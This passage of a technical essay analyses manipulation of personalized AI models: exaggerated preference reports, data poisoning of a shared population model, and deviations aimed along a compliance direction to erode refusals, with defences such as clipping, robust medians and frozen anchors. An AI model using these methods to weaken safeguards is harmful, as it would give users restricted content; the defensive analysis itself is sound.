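| Shrinkage, then clipping to ±2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 or more |
| One report under Huber loss, threshold 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 or more |
| Clipping to ±2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 or more |

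The Huber loss and the combination of shrinkage and clipping both cap a user's influence, but a moderate user still gains by exaggerating under either one.

Users also need to know that they can't gain by misreporting. Gonczarowski and colleagues note that participants in strategyproof mechanisms often choose strategies that can't help them, perhaps because nobody explained the rule in a way that makes its strategyproofness obvious. They recommend describing the rule as a choice from a menu. For a personalized model, the menu could be a bluntness slider that runs from −2 to 2, so users would have no reason to wonder whether asking for 6 would help.

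### Several weights, budgets and prices

With several weights, a company might project each user's deviation onto a ball of radius R. Projection selects the allowed model closest to the reported one, so honesty is optimal for a user who cares about every weight equally. Most people probably care about some weights more than others. Suppose a user's ideal deviation is 3 on both bluntness and brevity, R is 3, and errors in bluntness bother this user nine times as much as errors in brevity. An honest report gives 2.12 on both, for a weighted squared error of 7.7. If the user instead reports 3 on bluntness and only 1.6 on brevity, projection gives 2.65 and 1.41, and the error falls to 3.6.

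The system could prevent this by learning how much each weight matters to the user and choosing the best point in the ball accordingly. Limiting each weight to its own interval is simpler. If a user's satisfaction is a sum of single-peaked terms, one per weight, they can't gain on one weight by misreporting another.

A KL budget is also a menu, since the system picks from a fixed set of policies the one with the highest average reported reward. A user who wants the highest average true reward therefore does best by reporting honestly. Exaggerating every reward by the same factor doesn't change which policy is picked, because the budget doesn't depend on the scale of rewards.

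A fixed KL penalty gives users a reason to exaggerate without limit. With β = 0.5, a style that the base policy uses half the time rises to 88% if the user reports a reward gap of 1 and to 98% if they report 2. More generally, if a user multiplies all their true rewards by c before reporting them, the derivative of the average true reward under the optimal policy with respect to c is Var(r)/β, where Var(r) is the variance of the true reward across that policy's responses. This is positive as long as those responses differ in true reward, so increasing c always raises the user's average true reward.

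Auction theory helps explain the difference. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) describes the taxation principle, the version of the menu argument for goods with prices. In a truthful auction, the price of a bundle can depend on other people's bids but not on the buyer's own, and each buyer receives the bundle with the greatest value minus price. A KL penalty resembles such a price list because it assigns each policy a price of β times its divergence from the base policy, but the user doesn't pay that price. The system subtracts it from the reported reward when choosing a policy, while the user receives the whole true reward. The squared penalty behind linear shrinkage works the same way. If the company charged users these amounts, exaggerating would no longer benefit them, because they would pay more for the extra personalization than it was worth to them. Charging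 people for having unusual tastes would be hard to defend, though.

### Noise and adaptive menus

The menu argument assumes that the system can identify the best allowed model for a user from honest reports, but in practice it can only estimate it. Suppose the honest outlier's true weight of 2 is exactly at the edge of the interval, and the average of ten honest ratings has a standard error of 1. Clipping corrects the average when it falls above 2, which happens half the time, but not when it falls below. The average squared error is 0.5. If the user instead reports as if their weight were 3, the error drops to 0.08, because clipping removes any overshoot. A user with average tastes gains nothing from exaggerating, because clipping limits their errors equally in both directions.

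Noise in other people's data can also make it a mistake for a user to report honestly. *The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) considers a user who reports a yes-or-no characteristic to a system that wants to give them their ideal outcome. The system uses a small sample of other people to estimate how the characteristic affects the ideal outcome, with a regression that leaves the characteristic out unless its estimated effect is large enough.

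As an example of this result, suppose that programmers' ideal bluntness is 1 and everyone else's is 0. The system has one observation from each group, and each observation has an error of −1 with probability 3/4 or +3 with probability 1/4. The system uses occupation only if the observed difference is at least 4, which happens only when the programmer's error is +3 and the other person's is −1. In that case, which has a probability of 19%, the system estimates a bluntness of 4 for programmers and −1 for everyone else. A programmer who answers honestly then gets a model that is 3 units too blunt, while one who denies being a programmer gets a model that is only 2 units too polite. The answer has no effect in any other case, so programmers do better by denying their occupation.

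The user's answer matters only when errors have made the effect look large. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that honesty remains optimal even with the penalty if the errors are symmetric or absent. Shrinkage alone creates no incentive to misreport here because a user cannot exaggerate a yes-or-no answer. With asymmetric errors, however, the incentive can persist even in large samples.

Uncertainty can also discourage manipulation. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that pays people to make sustainable choices, such as taking public transport, and offers more to those who need more persuading. A commuter who already likes trains could pretend to prefer driving. But the regulator infers preferences from past trips, so the commuter would have to drive more often and miss the payment on each of those days. The paper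 proves an upper bound on what a person can gain by faking, which falls as it becomes harder for the regulator to tell types of people apart. It illustrates this effect in simulations with data on Londoners' travel choices.

For an assistant, this is a reason to learn from choices that have consequences for the user. A user loses nothing by giving a false thumbs-up, but one who must work with the response they pick is left with a response they like less if they misreport. This deters misreporting only if the false behavior is unpleasant, so it wouldn't deter the false reporter, who has no strong view on tone. Araldo and colleagues also assume that a manipulator imitates one fixed type of person throughout, so their bound doesn't cover someone who changes tactics.

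Another mistake is to raise the limit in response to the user's reports. Suppose a company normally allows deviations of up to 1 but raises the limit to 2 for people whose reports average at least 3, to accommodate strong tastes. A user whose true preference is 2 gets a model at 1 by reporting honestly and a model at 2 by reporting 3. Since some report leads to the model at 2, it was already on this user's menu, but the honest report didn't select it. A limit that grows with the number of reports similarly rewards people for sending the same report repeatedly. The company can safely base the limit on something the user's reports don't affect, such as the age of the account.

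### What a small radius guarantees

A cap limits the gain from lying even when the rule inside it isn't strategyproof. Suppose that every possible personal model lies within R of μ, and that the user's utility changes by at most L per unit of distance between models. Any two possible models are then at most 2R apart, so switching from an honest report to any other gains at most

2RL.

A user can gain at most 2RL by misreporting, so the rule is epsilon-strategyproof with epsilon equal to 2RL. This holds for any estimator and any number of reports, even if the reports are noisy. The bound improves to RL if the honest result always lies between μ and the user's ideal, as it does under linear shrinkage without noise. The honest result is then at most D from the ideal, where D is the ideal's distance from μ, and no report can produce a result closer than D − R, so misreporting can bring the result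 at most R closer to the ideal.

The limit can also keep honest users from getting the model they want. If D is greater than R, even the best allowed model is D − R away from the user's ideal. With L = 1 and R = 0.5, nobody can gain more than 1 by lying, but the honest outlier, at D = 2, stays at least 1.5 from their ideal. Raising R to 2 lets the outlier reach their ideal, but also raises the bound on the gain from lying to 4. Strategyproof rules such as clipping avoid this trade-off because users gain nothing by lying, whatever the radius.

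The 2RL bound is useful when lying takes effort, because a user will not invent and keep up a false set of tastes if the effort outweighs 2RL. But L differs between people, and it can be large for a determined manipulator. Suppose that moving one unit closer to the ideal tone is worth 1 to an ordinary user, and that an answer to the restricted request is worth 100 to the false reporter. The deviation of 2 that earlier raised the probability of the restricted answer to 5.2% is then worth about 5 to the false reporter on every attempt.

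### What privacy adds

Differential privacy gives a similar guarantee for models that many people share. McSherry and Talwar observed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that a participant with limited effect on an outcome has limited incentive to lie. They showed that honesty is then approximately optimal whatever the other participants do.

The calculation takes two lines. The University of Pennsylvania's *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of course notes, puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing one person's report multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so honesty gives at least e^(−ε) times the expected utility of any lie. The gain from lying is therefore at most

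1 − e^(−ε),

which is less than ε. At ε = 0.1 it is at most 0.095, and at ε = 1 it is at most 0.63. At ε = 8, a level common in the private training experiments described earlier, the bound is 0.9997 and rules out almost nothing.

McSherry and Talwar point out that the guarantee automatically extends to coalitions, though it weakens as they grow. It weakens in the same way as one person uses more accounts.

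The guarantee also limits how much a user can gain by reporting honestly, because one report barely affects the outcome. A user with even a small outside reason to lie may therefore do better by lying.

As with private training, none of this limits how much people can affect their own models. Research on games with many players uses joint differential privacy, which is weaker than standard differential privacy. It requires only that one person's report have little effect on what everyone else receives. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) similarly limits each player's effect on other players' payoffs but not on their own. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2012) warns that the direct link between privacy and honesty doesn't carry over to joint differential privacy.

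Limiting each person's influence does leave little incentive to misreport if the system computes an equilibrium, in which each person's recommended action is already the best response to everyone else's. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) explains that a person can't change other people's actions much by lying, and the system already recommends the best response to those actions. If the equilibrium is accurate to within α, a person who reports honestly and follows the recommendation does within 2ε + α of the best they could do.

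A company could combine private training with a menu in much the same way. It would train the population model with a privacy guarantee of ε, center a fixed interval on the result and clip each user's reported weight to that interval, which serves as the menu. For any given population model, a user gets the best available personal model by reporting honestly. Lying can therefore help a user only by shifting the population model, and on a utility scale from 0 to 1 that gain is at most 1 − e^(−ε), by the same calculation.

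### Paying for honest reports

A company can also reward honesty directly. *Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2018) considers an analyst fitting a linear model to data from people who value their privacy. Each person has features the analyst can verify, such as measurements from a medical exam, and a response nobody can check, such as a survey answer. People may lie about the response to protect their privacy or to earn a higher payment.

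The analyst must limit each person's effect on the result to offer privacy, but ordinary linear regression sets no limit. With one feature, the fitted slope is Σxy/Σx². If everyone's feature is close to zero and Σx² is 0.01, a person with x = 0.1 who misreports their response by 1 moves the slope by 0.1/0.01 = 10. Ridge regression adds a penalty of γ times the squared slope, which changes the denominator to Σx² + γ. With γ = 1, the same misreport moves the slope by about 0.1. If features and responses are bounded, the penalty limits each person's effect on the slope in every possible dataset, so the analyst can add enough noise to hide it.

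The payments reward agreement with predictions from other people's data, a method called peer prediction. Let p be the response that other people's data predict for this person, and let q be the prediction that follows from the person's own report. The payment is

a − b(p − 2pq + q²),

which for a given p is highest when q = p. With ordinary regression, the estimate from other people's data is right on average, so the person expects p to match their honest q and maximizes their payment by telling the truth.

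Ridge regression undermines this because it pulls p toward zero. If an honest report implies q = 2 but the person expects the penalty to lower p to 1.8, they gain (0.2)² · b = 0.04b by changing their report so that q = 1.8. The paid participant therefore has a reason to understate, to match the shrunken prediction, whereas the user of a personal model has a reason to exaggerate, to cancel the shrinkage.

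Cummings and colleagues solve the problem for large groups. They let γ grow with the number of people n, but more slowly than n, so that the bias it introduces disappears as the data accumulate. They also split participants into two groups at random and pay each person according to a private estimate computed from the other group's data. As n grows, honesty becomes approximately optimal for all but a vanishing share of participants, the estimate converges to the truth, and the total payment approaches zero. The payment result requires that there be no fixed cost per participant and that privacy costs fall quickly as the privacy guarantee gets stronger.

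The mechanism uses joint differential privacy because each participant's payment must be able to depend on their own report. If the payment were fully private too, it would be nearly the same whatever the participant reported and couldn't reward honesty.

This scheme could help a company collect honest data for the population model, but it can't check what a user reports about how they differ from the population. It assumes that one linear model describes everyone, apart from random noise. If a user has an unusual taste for bluntness that nothing else about them predicts, other people's data contain no information about it, so agreement with those data can't show whether the user is telling the truth.

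### When users adapt to the model

A company's attempt to reduce misreporting by understanding its users better can backfire, as Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) show in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. In their model, a platform announces its algorithm and the set of user types it can recognize, then repeatedly makes recommendations and updates its beliefs about a user. A naive user responds to each recommendation on its merits, while a strategic user considers how each response will affect later recommendations. The music experiment described earlier tested an adapted version of this model.

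In their example, the platform recognizes three types of people: horror fans, comedy fans and fans of both. One user loves horror and also enjoys a few comedies. If this user clicks on everything they like, the platform classifies them as a fan of both and fills half the feed with comedies, most of which they dislike. If they ignore the comedies, the platform classifies them as a horror fan and the feed improves. The platform also benefits because this user now clicks more often.

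Suppose the platform then adds a fourth type that matches the user's clicks more closely but leads to recommendations the user dislikes. The old strategy no longer works, and the user may switch to one that earns the platform less. Cen and colleagues prove that a richer set of user types can lower the platform's payoff, both in this example and in a more general model. The general result shows that some combination of user preferences and types causes such a loss, but not that these losses are common. With naive users, a richer set doesn't cause this loss, as long as it never hurts the platform when people's behavior stays fixed.

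They also prove that data collected under one algorithm can badly mispredict results under another, even when the two are nearly identical. A company that replaces shrinkage with clipping has the same problem. If w was 1/2, people with a true weight of 1 had learned to report 2. Clipping these old reports to the interval from −2 to 2 leaves them at 2, so these people get models twice as far from the population as they want. The company would need to explain the new rule and then collect new reports.

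### Strategyproof but unsafe

A rule can be strategyproof and still produce bad results. Cen and colleagues give the example of a platform that recommends only videos that everyone dislikes, where nobody can improve their feed by lying. They propose offering several algorithms, so that users can pick the one that suits them instead of trying to steer a single algorithm.

The menu of models a company offers can also include dangerous ones. The menu argument concerns a user's preferences over personal models, which may differ from their tastes in responses. The false reporter doesn't care about tone but prefers a model with a high weight on bluntness, because it answers the restricted request more often. If a company offers a slider from −2 to 2, this person can set it to 2 without misreporting their preferences over models. Clipping gives them their favorite model on the menu, as a strategyproof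 rule must, and that model has a 5.2% chance of giving a restricted answer. A KL budget would similarly give a user who openly asks for restricted behavior as much of it as the budget allows. To prevent this, the company has to exclude the models that produce such behavior before it consults the user's reports.

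## Can a user move the population model that anchors everyone?

Every limit so far restricts distance from the population model μ, and most of the calculations held μ fixed. But a company usually fits μ to the same reports that train the personal models, so the penalty that pulls each user's model toward μ also pulls μ toward each user's model.

If one user shifts μ by Δ, everyone else's models move too, each by (1 − w)Δ, where w is the shrinkage weight for that model. The model of someone who has sent ninety reports barely changes, but a new user's model moves by the full Δ. Any interval or ball centered on μ also moves, so the whole population can drift while every user stays within their cap.

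### Joint fitting gives active users more weight

Suppose the system chooses μ and all the personal weights together, by minimizing the sum over users of the expression that produced the shrinkage weight. Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero makes μ the average of the personal weights. But each personal weight is itself μ + w_u(x̄_u − μ), and substituting this gives

μ = Σ w_u x̄_u / Σ w_u.

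The population value is therefore an average of users' reports, with each user counted in proportion to their shrinkage weight, w. This is statistically sound because an average of many reports is more precise than an average of few. It also means that users can increase their influence on everyone else by repeating themselves, which raises w.

If ten honest users send five ratings each, averaging 0, and k = 10, a manipulator who sends five ratings of 3, the maximum, moves μ to 0.27. Ninety such ratings move μ to 0.64, which raises the honest users' own models by 0.43. A new user then starts at 0.64, and with a KL penalty of β = 0.5 the restricted answer is about 3.6 times as likely for them as it would be without the manipulator. With 10,000 honest users, the ninety ratings would move μ by about 0.0008, so the problem is worst for small populations, such as when a company fits a separate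 population model for each customer's team.

### Squared and unsquared penalties

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, study joint fitting in a more general form. In the notation used here, their system minimizes

Σ L_u(θ_u, D_u) + Σ R(μ, θ_u)

over μ and every θ_u. The loss L_u measures how badly θ_u fits the data D_u from user u, and R is a penalty on the distance between θ_u and μ.

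Farhadkhani and colleagues want a personalized learning system to have a property they call local PAC* learning, after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of learnability. A system has this property if honest users who supply enough data get personal models within any chosen distance of the ones they prefer, with any chosen probability below 1. This must hold whatever data other people supply, though how much data an honest user needs may depend on what the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have the property when users answer sufficiently varied questions. A Bradley-Terry model of choices with fixed features is a form of logistic regression, so the result covers it.

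Local PAC* learning gives honest people a reason to keep reporting, since they eventually get the personal model they want. It also lets a manipulator move their personal model to any value by answering as someone with that model would. How far this moves μ depends on R.

With the squared penalty λ‖μ − θ_u‖², user u pulls on μ with a force of 2λ‖μ − θ_u‖, which has no upper limit. If ten honest users have personal weights that average 0 and enough data to keep them there, a manipulator with a personal weight of 22 moves μ to 2. With the unsquared penalty λ‖μ − θ_u‖, the force is never more than λ, however extreme the personal model is. For a single weight, μ then settles at the median. If the ten honest weights are −1.5, −1, −0.7, −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1 and 1.5, the manipulator can move μ only as far as −0.1 or 0.1.

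Farhadkhani and colleagues tested both penalties on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each. One strategic user wanted the shared model to read every digit as the next one, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. This user succeeded under the squared penalty but not under the unsquared one.

The strategic user in that test sent false model updates, which is possible in federated learning, where people's devices compute updates and send them to a central server. A company gains little protection by collecting reports and doing the computing itself. The paper's main theorem shows that if the losses are convex and the system has local PAC* learning, false data can reach any target that a converging series of false updates can reach. In a second MNIST test with the squared penalty, 2,000 false data points were enough to relabel every digit, against 60,000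 honest ones. Some of the false images had impossible pixel values, and an equally effective attack using valid images needed much more data.

A setup with eleven participants and a simple classifier is very different from a deployed assistant, and the theorem assumes that users can send unlimited data. A cap on reports removes that ability, but it also prevents local PAC* learning, which is why the honest outlier was stuck at 1.33 under a limit of twenty ratings. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that one data point can move the shared model to any target, but the point's size must grow with the number of users, so a simple outlier check could catch it. Achieving the same effect with points of ordinary size requires a number of points that grows with the square of the number of users, which a cap would also prevent.

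The unsquared penalty also changes how personal models shrink, which can hurt honest users. With noise variance 10 and λ = 1, a user's estimate is their average report moved toward μ by 10/n, or μ itself if the average is within 10/n of it. After five reports averaging 2, the honest outlier's estimate is 0, compared with 0.67 under the squared penalty. After ninety reports with the same average, it is 1.89 instead of 1.8. New users with unusual tastes therefore get less personalization, while established ones get slightly more. A company can avoid this by keeping the squared penalty for personal models and computing μ separately with a median.

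### Honest disagreement hides manipulation

No rule for computing μ can be fully robust when honest people disagree. Suppose that 90 of 100 users report a weight of 0 and ten report 2. If the ten who report 2 are manipulators, the honest average is 0. If they are honest and ten of the users who report 0 are manipulators, the honest average is 20/90, or 0.22. The reports are identical in both cases, so a rule that gives the correct average in the first case is off by 0.22 in the second.

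In general, F manipulators among N users can force an error of F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two honest users. Farhadkhani and colleagues derive this bound for false data from earlier theorems about false updates, and show that no such guarantee is possible once manipulators make up half the users. More data from each person doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about who is honest. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024) notes that this error can grow until learning from other people is no longer worthwhile.

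One response is to share less of the model between users. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) have users jointly learn a set of features while each fits personal weights on them, much as in the reward-feature system of Barreto and colleagues. The server combines updates to the features with a robust rule, such as a median or an average that drops extreme values. The error of such a rule is at most proportional to how much the honest updates differ. If one set of features can describe everyone, then once users have fitted their own weights, their honest updates to the features differ only because of noise and remaining errors in the features. Toso and colleagues prove that the lasting error from disagreement then disappears, given enough data per user and a small enough share of manipulators.

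This protects the features but provides no μ. Users in this approach fit personal weights without shrinking them toward anything, so a new user has no population value to start from. If a company averages the personal weights to create one, the disagreement returns.

### Lipschitz resilience

A company can instead accept some error and limit how much of it one person can cause. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) considers voters who each score a few of many alternatives. It calls a voting rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing everything one voter submitted changes each alternative's final score by at most L, whatever anyone submitted. F voters together can then change a score by at most F · L. For a population model, L-Lipschitz resilience means that I_pop is at most L for each weight.

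The average fails this test, and so does the median. A median is hard to move when many honest people have voted, but if nobody else has scored an alternative, one voter sets its median to anything they like. Allouah and colleagues' solution is the quadratically regularized median, the value z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − x_u|,

where x_u is the score from voter u. Each voter pulls with a force of at most 1, and the squared term pulls back toward zero with a force of z/L. This is the balance that gave clipped updates a ceiling of C/λ. The table shows the result for L = 0.1.

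| Scores submitted | Average | Median | Regularized median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter gives 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Ten voters give 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A hundred voters give 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A hundred give 1, one gives 1,000 | 10.9 | 1 | 1 |

At L = 0.1, ten sincere people who all give a 5 produce a score of only 1, because the rule limits their influence as it would limit that of ten manipulators. It takes fifty such voters to produce a score of 5. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can guarantee recovering every preference that a majority of active voters share.

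For a personalized assistant, the difference between the two medians matters most for weights that few people have reported on, such as preferences about unusual requests. If 10,000 honest users have weights with a standard deviation of 1, one manipulator moves either median by only about 0.0001.

Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos by how widely they would recommend them, has used Lipschitz-resilient rules since September 2023. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes its scoring system, which had by then processed more than 190,000 comparisons from over 10,000 active users. To defend against people with several accounts, the system first assigns each account a level of trust, based on verified email addresses and on users vouching for each other, and converts trust into voting rights. It then fits a preference model to each user's comparisons,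 puts the models on a common scale, combines them and converts the results to scores between −100 and 100.

The combining step uses a variant of the regularized median with L = 0.1. It targets the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the median, which favors videos that nearly everyone rates well over videos that divide people. In this step, one user with full voting rights can move a video's displayed score from 0 to at most about 10. In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, a smaller L made the scores more resistant to untrustworthy users, while a larger L made them more accurate when most users were trustworthy.

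Tournesol publishes shared scores but doesn't anchor users' models to them. Its pipeline, Solidago, shrinks each user's scores toward zero when it fits that user's preference model. Users therefore influence the shared scores but not the reverse, so the feedback that joint fitting creates doesn't occur.

### Labelers who want different policies

Users may also care about the shared model itself. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who label pairs of responses to train one policy that everyone will use. The company wants the policy with the highest average utility, but each labeler wants the one they like best.

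Fitting each person's reward weights and adding them up isn't strategyproof in this setting. In one of the paper's examples, labeler 1 cares only about the first of two features and labeler 2 only about the second. Response A scores 1/2 on both features, and response B scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. If both label honestly, the system picks A, which is worth 1/2 to each labeler, for a total of 1. If labeler 1 also pretends to dislike the second feature as much as labeler 2 likes it, their weights on that feature cancel. The system then picks B, which is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2.

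The damage can be much larger than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeler claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including that labeler, actually cares about. The chosen policy's average utility falls from close to the best possible to almost zero, however many honest labelers there are, and the dishonest labeler gains only a tiny amount.

Requiring full strategyproofness can also greatly reduce average utility. With N labelers and utilities between 0 and 1, any strategyproof method must in some case fall short of the best average utility by at least (N − 1)/N. The proof turns the training method into an election by treating each response as a candidate. If the method is strategyproof, so is the election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, extended to rules that use chance, implies that such an election can only be a lottery over two kinds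 of rule: those where one voter decides alone, and those where the outcome always comes from a fixed pair of candidates.

Suppose each of N labelers has a different favorite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and that they all share the same second choice, worth nearly 1 to everyone. The best policy gives that second choice, for an average utility near 1. A rule that lets one person decide gives that person's favorite, for an average of about 1/N, or 0.1 with ten labelers. A rule that chooses between a fixed pair of responses doesn't help, because with enough candidates the pair will usually leave out the shared second choice.

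This is a worst case, and real preferences may give better results. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tested a strategyproof rule that picks a person at random and follows their preferences, using data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. In theory the rule can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, but it lost only a limited share on these four datasets. Near-total loss requires a few people with very strong preferences opposing a large majority with weak ones, and the data didn't have that structure.

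Their analysis also suggests that adding up personal weights is so easy to exploit because users can exaggerate the size of their fitted weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary training on pooled choices is strategyproof if labelers always choose the response they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face. Under those conditions, training amounts to a vote on each question, and a vote has no size to exaggerate.

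Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise called the pessimistic median. It fits each labeler's weights by maximum likelihood, surrounds each estimate with a region of plausible values, and takes the median across labelers separately for each weight. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favorable medians these regions allow. If everyone's reported weights were known exactly, the rule would be strategyproof, because a labeler whose weight is already on one side of the median can't pull the median toward that side by exaggerating.

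Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. For d features and n choices per labeler, the possible gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many choices halve it. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Rewards are linear in known features.
- The company fixes the pairs, and each labeler's pairs cover the features of every policy the system might choose.
- The average feature values that policies can achieve form a box, so the policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others.

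The box assumption is doubtful for language models, since a blunter response usually has fewer caveats.

The guarantee on quality is weaker. With d features, N labelers and n choices from each labeler, the shortfall in average utility is at most about √(d/N) + N√(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming good coverage. With ten features and 100 labelers, the first term is 0.32, and the second term is that small only if each person makes a million choices. This is only an upper bound, so the method may do far better in practice, but it doesn't guarantee good results from realistic amounts of data.

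### Protecting the population model

The simplest protection is to freeze μ. The company estimates it once, from people it has chosen and verified, and no user's reports can change it afterward. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022) argues that the most accurate large models need unverified data from huge numbers of users, so securing them makes them much less accurate. The argument relies on the difficulty of robustly estimating an average with very many dimensions when people differ widely, so it is much weaker for a population model with a few dozen weights. If tastes have a standard deviation of 1, a panel of 5,000 people whose tastes the company has measured well gives each weight a standard error of only 0.014. The bigger risks are that the panel leaves out some kinds of users and that tastes change after the freeze.

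If μ has to follow current users, the company can combine their reports using a robust rule such as the regularized median. It can also leave each user's own data out of the μ that anchors that user. The menu argument supports leaving it out because, as Wojtowicz and colleagues note, a person's menu may depend only on other people's reports. An interval around a μ that includes the user's own reports breaks this condition.

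For example, suppose ten other users report weights that average 0, μ is the plain average of everyone's reports, and each personal model must lie within 1 of μ. A user with a true weight of 3 gets 1.27 by reporting honestly. By reporting 22, they move μ to 2 and get exactly 3. If the company leaves this user's report out of μ, their interval runs from −1 to 1 whatever they report, and reporting honestly gets them 1, the closest they can get to 3.

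To leave a user's data out of μ, the company needs to average other people's original reports rather than their fitted models. Those models contain a trace of the user's reports if the system shrank them toward a μ that included those reports. When the population model is a large network, training a separate copy for each user would take too much computation. The company could instead divide users into ten groups, train ten population models that each omit one group's data, and anchor each group to the model trained without its data.

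The table compares these options for 100 honest users, whose weights have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one manipulator who reports 1,000.

| How the company sets μ | Shift in the manipulator's own μ | Shift in everyone else's μ | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.9 | 9.9 | No limit on influence |
| Regularized median, L = 0.1 | about 0.01 | about 0.01 | Stays near its starting value when few people report |
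| Plain average of other users | 0 | 10 | Doesn't protect anyone else |
| Regularized median of other users | 0 | about 0.01 | Many separate values of μ to compute |
| Frozen | 0 | 0 | Goes out of date |

Leaving out a user's own data removes the incentive to lie for someone who cares only about their own model. It does not stop someone who wants to change other people's models, so it must be combined with a robust rule.

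A company can also center the regularized median on the frozen panel's value instead of zero. Suppose L is 0.001 and the tastes of 10,000 honest users have moved 0.5 away from the panel's. The new μ then moves by about 0.44. A single account can shift it by at most 0.001, and a hundred colluding accounts can shift it by at most 0.1.

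## Does a small deviation from the population keep safety behavior intact?

A robust μ prevents any single person from moving the population model far, and a cap on every personal deviation keeps each user's model within a known distance of it. Whether this protects refusals depends on the direction of the user's deviation.

### The same distance in different directions

Suppose a personal model has weights on five features. Four describe style: bluntness, brevity, formality and humor. The fifth, compliance, measures how fully a response does what the user asked, and it is one unit higher for the restricted answer than for a refusal. One user changes each style weight by 1 and leaves the compliance weight alone, so their model is √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 from μ. Another user raises only the compliance weight, by 2. A ball of radius 2 around the population model allows both. If the restricted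 answer and the refusal have the same style, the first user still has a 0.1% chance of getting the restricted answer, while the second has a 5.2% chance with a KL penalty of β = 0.5.

More generally, let v be the difference in features between the restricted answer and a refusal. A deviation δ changes the reward gap between them by v · δ, so only the part of δ that points along v matters. Take a model with 1,000 weights and a v of length 1. An honest user whose deviation has length 2 and a random direction typically changes the gap by about 2/√1000 = 0.06, which raises the probability of the restricted answer to at most about 0.11%. A manipulator can point a deviation of the same length along v and change the gap by 2. A company that tested its cap only on ordinary users would wrongly conclude that a distance of 2 is harmless. A KL budget averaged over prompts has a similar weakness, since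 a user can use all of it on restricted requests.

Real networks also seem to be much more sensitive in some directions than in others. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, cite pruning experiments in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behavior, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. For a small change Δ in the weights, they approximate the KL divergence on safety-related prompts as

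½ · ΔᵀFΔ,

where the Fisher matrix F records how strongly the model's responses to those prompts depend on each direction in weight space. Suppose F is 100 along one direction and 1 along four others. Moving 0.2 along the sensitive direction produces a divergence of 2 nats. Moving 0.1 along each of the other four covers the same distance and produces 0.02 nats.

One remedy is to keep training away from the sensitive directions. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes Safe LoRA, which projects each fine-tuning update onto a subspace associated with safe behavior. *RefusalGuard* (2026) is designed to preserve the internal structure that produces refusals while the model learns a new task.

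Springer and colleagues argue that fixed projections can fail because training follows a curved path. Their theorem assumes that safety depends on a few sharp directions, that training initially avoids them, and that the curvature of the training loss bends the path toward them. Early in training, the damage to safety then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time can multiply the damage by 16. Projecting every update would block drift along the original directions, but the sensitive directions change as the weights change.

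They confirmed on two small models that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but computing the curvature that the theorem requires took too much compute. They also fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and measured how much each update overlapped with the sensitive directions. The overlap mostly distinguished harmful datasets from harmless ones when they trained all the weights, but not when they trained adapters, which many personalized systems use. A company therefore can't yet rely on an overlap score to certify a personal adapter as safe.

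A reward model with fixed features avoids the problem of moving directions because v is the same for any user weights. The policy trained on that reward may still have this problem.

### Personal reward models on a safety benchmark

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, directly tested whether personalization harms safety. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a general-purpose reward model for each user, then tested the copies on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

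The experiments used three preference datasets. Reddit TL;DR contains real people's choices between summaries, and the experiments kept only the five most active annotators. PersonalLLM simulates eight users by combining existing reward models. P-SOUPS simulates users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, so some users disagree about every pair of responses. For comparison, the experiments also included one model per dataset trained on all users' choices.

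| Preference data | Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| TL;DR | Individual | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| TL;DR | Pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| PersonalLLM | Individual | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| PersonalLLM | Pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| P-SOUPS | Individual | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% |

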